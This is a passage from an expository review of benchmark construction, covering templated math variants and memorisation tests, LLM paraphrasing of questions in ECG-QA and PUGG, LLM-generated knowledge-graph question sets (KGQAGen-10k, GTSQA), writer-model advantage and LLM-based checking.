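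The post argues that many of these clauses weren't irrelevant. In one, a reviewer had decided that three of a player's baskets were worth two points instead of three, which could well change the total. A second model, GPT-5.5, classified only 117 of the 945 clauses as irrelevant. On the questions containing those clauses, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, which is within the range of chance. When Opus classified the clauses instead, it kept 36% of them rather than 12%, and the result was the same.

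So these models seem to ignore a clause when it is clearly irrelevant. But the filter may have removed misleading clauses along with ambiguous ones. For example, it rejected a mention of last month's sale price as ambiguous, and o1-preview got a similar problem about last year's prices wrong. It also isn't obvious that the clause about Oliver's small kiwis is ambiguous, since a small kiwi is still a kiwi. The original questions would help settle this.

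The post describes the benchmark as saturated on ordinary variants with new names and numbers, and stronger models have appeared since. Enevoldsen and colleagues' use of Claude Opus 4.8 also suggests saturation. When a strong model gets a school problem wrong, the problem itself is now worth checking for errors.

### What fresh fillers show about memorised questions

A memorised answer would still be correct if only the names in a problem changed, but not if the numbers changed. The 2024 results fit that pattern, with scores staying close to the original when only the names changed. But larger numbers would produce the same pattern by making the arithmetic harder, so the pattern alone doesn't show that a model had memorised anything.

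The results for phi-2 help to distinguish memory from trouble with arithmetic as explanations for its lower score on the variants. When the model had to write a program instead of giving an answer, its score on the variants rose from 40% to 67%, while its score on the originals rose slightly, from 60% to 63%. Trouble with arithmetic explains this better than memory does, because if memory had raised the score on the originals, that score should have dropped when the model wrote programs. However, the two formats differ in other ways, and phi-2 also left many questions unanswered in the standard format.

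Memorisation is more plausible for Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B. Their scores fell significantly only with the standard worked examples, and larger numbers didn't explain the falls. Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except patterns learned in training, but they couldn't rule out extreme sensitivity to format.

Researchers testing for memorised answers could draw new numbers of the same size as the old ones, so that they are less likely to mistake the effect of harder arithmetic for memorisation. Running the same comparison on newly written problems that no model could have seen would also help, because any drop in accuracy on those would have to come from the inserted names and numbers or from the template.

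A result in which accuracy does not fall is also hard to interpret. A model might have learned the steps for the cooking problem from the original and its published solution. It would then solve every variant and still fail on an unfamiliar problem of the same difficulty.

Developers can also train models on the variants, since the templates are public. Such training sometimes generalizes to other templates. Mondorf and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on difficult variants it had got wrong and tested it on templates it hadn't trained on, where its accuracy rose from 69% to 83%. Training on easier variants raised it only to 73%. But when Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 variants of 50 templates with one added clause, the model improved only slightly on other problems with one added clause and got worse on those with two.

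Enevoldsen and colleagues present templates as a way to prevent overfitting, because one template can yield millions of variants. This works against a model that memorises answers, but much less well against one that learns procedures, because 100 procedures are enough to solve every variant that GSM-Symbolic can generate.

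## Language models as writers of paraphrases and questions

Template questions often sound unnatural, so builders have traditionally had people reword them. A language model can reword them almost instantly, and can also write whole questions without a template. But it sometimes changes a question's meaning, and a program that only computes answers can't detect this.

### One template with ten wordings

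*ECG-QA* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to reword questions about electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The researchers started with 16,054 ten-second recordings whose labels a cardiologist had validated, and wrote 70 templates that a medical expert checked.

One template is "Does this ECG show symptoms of {symptom}?" The researchers asked ChatGPT for 20 paraphrases that kept the slot. They dropped those that strayed too far from the original and corrected any that had altered a medical term. Then they randomly chose seven wordings for training and three for the test. Each test wording has a close match among the training wordings:

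| Test wording | Closest training wording |
|---|---|
| Are there any indications of {symptom} in this ECG? | Are there any manifestations of {symptom} on this ECG? |
| Does this ECG display any features of {symptom}? | Does this ECG reveal any signs of {symptom}? |
| Can {symptom} be detected from this ECG? | Is {symptom} detectable from this ECG? |

The other four training wordings are "Is {symptom} present in this ECG?", "Is there evidence of {symptom} on this ECG?", "Can the presence of {symptom} be identified from this ECG?" and "Is {symptom} indicated by this ECG?"

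A program fills the slot with a label such as "conduction disturbance", picks a recording and one of the wordings, and takes the answer from the recording's labels. If the cardiologist's report described a diagnosis as uncertain, the gold answer is "not sure".

This is a mild paraphrase split, since all ten wordings are complete sentences containing "this ECG". Oh and colleagues acknowledge that medical practitioners might have written more varied paraphrases.

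Some paraphrases also changed the template's meaning, even after hand editing. Another template is about whether a recording shows any abnormal symptom, including unusual wave shapes. One paraphrase of it uses the phrase "irregular cardiac activity", which a cardiologist could take to mean an uneven heartbeat. For a recording with a steady rhythm but inverted T-waves, the gold answer is "yes", though "no" would be a reasonable reply to the paraphrase.

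The wording of the questions reveals little about the answers, because the program pairs each question with recordings that have the symptom and recordings that don't, and picks the wording at random. On yes/no questions about a single recording, a blind baseline scored 67.7%, the same as always giving the most common answer, while the best model scored 74.6%.

### Answers computed from hundreds of documents

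*CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to paraphrase expert-written templates for questions about document collections of up to 10 million tokens (words or parts of words). One template asks which companies have higher basic earnings per share than diluted earnings per share, so a system has to find two figures for every company.

The gold answers come from a table that the tested systems never see:

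1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Qwen-Max read each document several times and extract figures such as revenue. (Two of the four collections already had structured data and skipped this step.)
2. A program keeps a figure only if a clear majority of the readings agree. It discards any document that has a field without a majority.
3. The program combines the figures into one table, typically with a row for each company or other subject.
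4. A language model translates the question into SQL, a database query language. Here it writes `SELECT company_name FROM financials WHERE basic_eps > diluted_eps`.
5. Running the SQL on the table gives the gold answer.

To check the table, people reviewed 1,000 extracted records from each of the two collections that models had read. They agreed with the models on 94% of the records from one collection and 99% from the other. Other people then examined the disagreements and agreed with the models every time.

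This is good evidence that the table is accurate, but it doesn't test the translation into SQL. If the model had written `>=` instead of `>`, the query would still have run, and the answer would have wrongly included every company whose two figures were equal. Lu and colleagues describe their answers as 100% accurate, which is true only if each SQL query means the same thing as its question.

### Word endings that depend on the filler

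Templates work in English partly because English names and nouns rarely change form. Polish names and nouns often do, which caused problems for Sawczyn, Viarenich and colleagues (2024) in *Developing PUGG for Polish*. They made part of their dataset, PUGG, by filling eight templates with entries and relations from Wikidata.

The English version of one template is "Whose {relation} is {person}?" Filling in the Polish version gave "Czyim dzieci jest Maria Gorecka?", which is about as wrong as "Whose children is Maria Gorecka?" The noun "dzieci" should be "dzieckiem".

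In a longer example, the name "Adam Mickiewicz" becomes "Adama Mickiewicza" because the question asks about his place of residence. The template's verb and pronoun also have to change from masculine to feminine, because the noun inserted for the kind of place is feminine. Storing every form of each name therefore wouldn't be enough, because the template's own words also depend on the fillers.

Sawczyn and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to correct the word endings without replacing words or changing their order. They then had it paraphrase the questions for variety, and used a program to remove any paraphrase whose wording differed too much from the original. One person checked the remaining 4,231 questions and kept 2,122. Some of the rejected questions were accurate but repeated a common pattern.

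Some of GPT-3.5's rewrites changed the meaning of the question. "Who is the creator of the web browser?" became a question about what material the web browser is made of. GPT-3.5 also often reversed a relation. For example, the answer to "Whose doctoral supervisor is Max Perutz?" is one of Perutz's students, such as Francis Crick, but GPT-3.5 rewrote the question to ask who supervised Perutz.

A filter that compares words is poor at catching a paraphrase that reverses a question's meaning by swapping two names, because the two questions have nearly the same words. It can even make the set of paraphrases worse by removing a good one with new wording and keeping a reversed one.

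### Questions written from a group of facts

A language model can also write a question directly from a subgraph, which is a small group of connected facts from a knowledge graph. Zhang and colleagues, whose audit found so many errors in older datasets, built their replacement, KGQAGen-10k, this way:

1. A program picks a well-known subject and collects about 15 facts about it from Wikidata.
2. GPT-4.1 decides whether the facts can support a question with at least two steps. If they can't, it suggests where to look, and the program adds more facts.
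3. GPT-4.1 writes a question, its answers and a query.
4. The program runs the query on Wikidata. If the results differ from GPT-4.1's answers, the smaller model GPT-4o-mini revises the query, with up to three attempts.
5. The program keeps the question only if the results and the answers match.

This left 10,787 of 15,451 questions. In a random sample of 300, the researchers judged 289 correct (96%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 94% to 98%).

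Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025), in *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, used a similar method for GTSQA, a set of 32,099 questions. GPT-4.1 again wrote the question and query together, and another model paraphrased the question. But when a query failed, the program discarded the question instead of repairing it, so only 10% to 25% of the candidates were kept.

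Discarding a question looks safer than repairing its query. The repairs in KGQAGen-10k change a query until it returns the answer GPT-4.1 had already given. If that answer was wrong, the repaired query could make it look confirmed.

### What running the query proves

Running a query can correct an incomplete answer. One GTSQA question asks for the director of a French-language Italian film adapted from *The Vicomte of Bragelonne*. GPT-4.1's answer was Fernando Cerchio. The query also returned Henri Decoin, who directed a second film that fits, so the dataset lists both directors.

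Some questions include a condition that a system can ignore and still answer correctly. One question is which instrument Yehonatan Geffen's child and Francis Lickerish both play. Wikidata lists only the guitar for Lickerish, so a system can ignore Geffen's child. A program can find these questions by removing conditions from the query and checking whether the answers stay the same. Cattaneo and colleagues found that 26% of their training questions had an unnecessary condition, and they allowed no such questions in the test set.

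A query's result may not answer the question paired with it. Suppose a query retrieves the people whose doctoral supervisor was Max Perutz and correctly returns Francis Crick. If a rewrite turns the question into "Who is Max Perutz's doctoral supervisor?", a system that correctly names Perutz's supervisor will be marked wrong. Rerunning the query won't reveal the error, because the query still runs and returns Crick.

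GTSQA has a mismatch of this kind. One original question asks for a baseball film from Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer that Clarence Brown produced, but the paraphrase asks for one that he directed. Brown did both on *Angels in the Outfield* (1951), so the answer happens to be right, but the query tests a different fact from the one in the question.

Checking the questions also takes more work than it did with templates. Once a person has compared a template with its logical form, they have checked the basic meaning of every question made from it. When a model writes each question separately, each can contain a different error, so each needs its own check.

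### The human audit of GTSQA

Cattaneo and colleagues had two reviewers from outside the project rate each of 150 test questions on how fluent and clear it was and whether it matched its query. The reviewers saw each query as a diagram.

| | Acceptable to both reviewers | Top rating from both |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 92.0% | 62.7% |
| Clarity | 92.7% | 85.3% |
| Match with the query | 92.0% | 73.3% |

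No question received the worst rating from both reviewers on any of the three criteria. Still, for 8% of the questions, at least one reviewer thought the query didn't match the question or couldn't tell whether it did. "Acceptable" also includes questions that mostly match, such as those that describe something a little too specifically.

Reviewers gave the top rating for matching 96% of the time on questions that needed a single fact, but 64% of the time on questions that needed a chain of four. The 64% figure comes from just seven questions. The sample was chosen to include many rare structures, so these results aren't averages for the whole dataset.

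The 96% for KGQAGen-10k isn't directly comparable, because its reviewers judged whether each question and answer were correct overall. Reviewers using that standard can miss serious problems, such as a question that states its own answer, which can test nothing even if the answer is true and the query matches. Cattaneo and colleagues found this flaw in 9.4% of KGQAGen-10k's test questions.

Cattaneo and colleagues also found that in 70.8% of the test questions, the subject from which the program started was one of the answers. Zhang and colleagues gave that subject to the systems they tested as the starting point for their search, which could lead a system straight to the answer. Cattaneo and colleagues were promoting a rival dataset, but anyone can check both figures by counting.

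### Whether the writer has an advantage

A model might score higher on questions it wrote itself, because it can recall the facts they cover or handles its own phrasing better. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions in KGQAGen-10k and GTSQA, and it had the highest score on each among the models that answered without a knowledge graph. It scored 57.0% on KGQAGen-10k, ahead of GPT-4o at 54.2%, and 34.0% on GTSQA, ahead of GPT-5-mini at 31.4%.

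Those results are consistent with a writer's advantage but don't establish it, because GPT-4.1 was one of the stronger models in each comparison and may have known more facts. Separating the two explanations requires having several models write questions and answer one another's.

Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, set up such an experiment. At least six models wrote questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs, and at least ten answered them. For each answering model, the researchers calculated a family advantage:

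```
family advantage = average score on questions by models from the same company
                 − average score on questions by other models
```

A model may score higher on questions written by its own company's models because those questions are easier. Suppose it scores 80% on them and 74% on questions written by other companies' models, a 6-point advantage. If unrelated models score 78% and 73% on the same two groups, 5 of those points reflect easier questions, and only 1 could come from the model's connection to the question writer.

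Zheng and colleagues report that self and family effects depended on the question set, so researchers cannot correct the writer's score by subtracting a fixed bonus. Using several models as writers and reporting the results for each is safer.

The quality of the questions also depends on which model writes them. The researchers removed questions that broke the rules of the task, were ambiguous or had a wrong gold answer, which eliminated 3.5% of GPT-5-mini's questions and 14.1% of Qwen3-Next-80B's. Models that wrote more faulty questions also tended to write questions that were worse at separating strong models from weak ones (a correlation of −0.62). A model's skill at answering questions was a poor predictor of its skill at writing them (a correlation of only 0.37).

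### Models that check other models

Language models also check much of this work, and their checks help most when they make different mistakes from the writer. Suppose three models each misread 5% of the figures in a document. If their errors are independent, two or more will misread the same figure only 0.7% of the time. A majority vote then removes most of the errors, but it removes none if all three models misread the same figures.

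For CorpusQA, the human check suggests that voting worked well. But discarding documents on which the models disagreed may have favoured those models and related ones, since they can read the remaining documents reliably. In the test on the smallest collections, models from the three companies whose models had extracted the data got the five highest scores out of eight. This is weak evidence of an advantage, because those companies also made some of the strongest models of 2025.

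DeepSeek-V3, which graded the answers, doesn't seem to have favoured the related model DeepSeek-R1, since R1 came sixth. In *BenchBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded about 22% of the answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from the same family, wrote and answered questions.

GTSQA checks whether GPT-4o-mini can answer each test question when given the necessary facts. A question passes if the model answers correctly twice. Of 1,630 questions, 1,575 passed as paraphrased, 47 passed only in their original wording, and 8 failed in both wordings.

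This check is good at finding questions whose facts are insufficient, but it can easily miss a change of meaning, so the high pass rate is only limited evidence that the paraphrases are accurate. A one-step question comes with a single fact containing just two names, one of which is already in the question. GPT-4o-mini could pick the other name even if the paraphrase had reversed the relation.

### Rankings on generated and human-written questions

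If a generated benchmark ranks systems in the same order as a human-written one, its flaws matter less to someone choosing a system. Cattaneo and colleagues report scores for three systems on both GTSQA and Mintaka, a set of human-written questions. Two of the systems, RoG and SubgraphRAG, find facts in a knowledge graph for GPT-5-mini to use, and the researchers had trained both on GTSQA.

| System | GTSQA | Mintaka |
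|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 31.4% | 79.1% |
| RoG | 67.5% | 79.7% |
| SubgraphRAG | 78.2% | 85.8% |

The three systems rank in the same order on both sets of questions, but only six orders are possible, so chance alone would produce a match one time in six. The gaps between the systems are very different. RoG improved on GPT-5-mini by 36 points on the generated questions and by less than 1 point on the human-written ones. GPT-5-mini could already answer most of Mintaka's questions on its own, which left a search system little to add.

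GTSQA's rankings also differ considerably from those on WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions. Cattaneo and colleagues explain this partly by the structure of the questions. PoG, for example, does well when one fact is enough but often stops searching too early on longer questions. The team also limited another system, GCR, to two-step paths because longer ones took too much computing. So these differences are weak evidence about whether having a language model word the questions changes the rankings.

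PUGG contains both template questions and questions that Sawczyn and colleagues collected from Google's search suggestions, so the two kinds can be compared within one dataset. Giving a language model facts from Wikidata raised its accuracy from 21.0% to 67.4% on the template questions, but only from 27.5% to 34.2% on the search questions. Wikidata doesn't always contain the answer to a search question, whereas the template questions exist only because a query found an answer there. Someone deciding whether to connect a model to Wikidata would therefore expect a much larger gain if they relied on the template questions.
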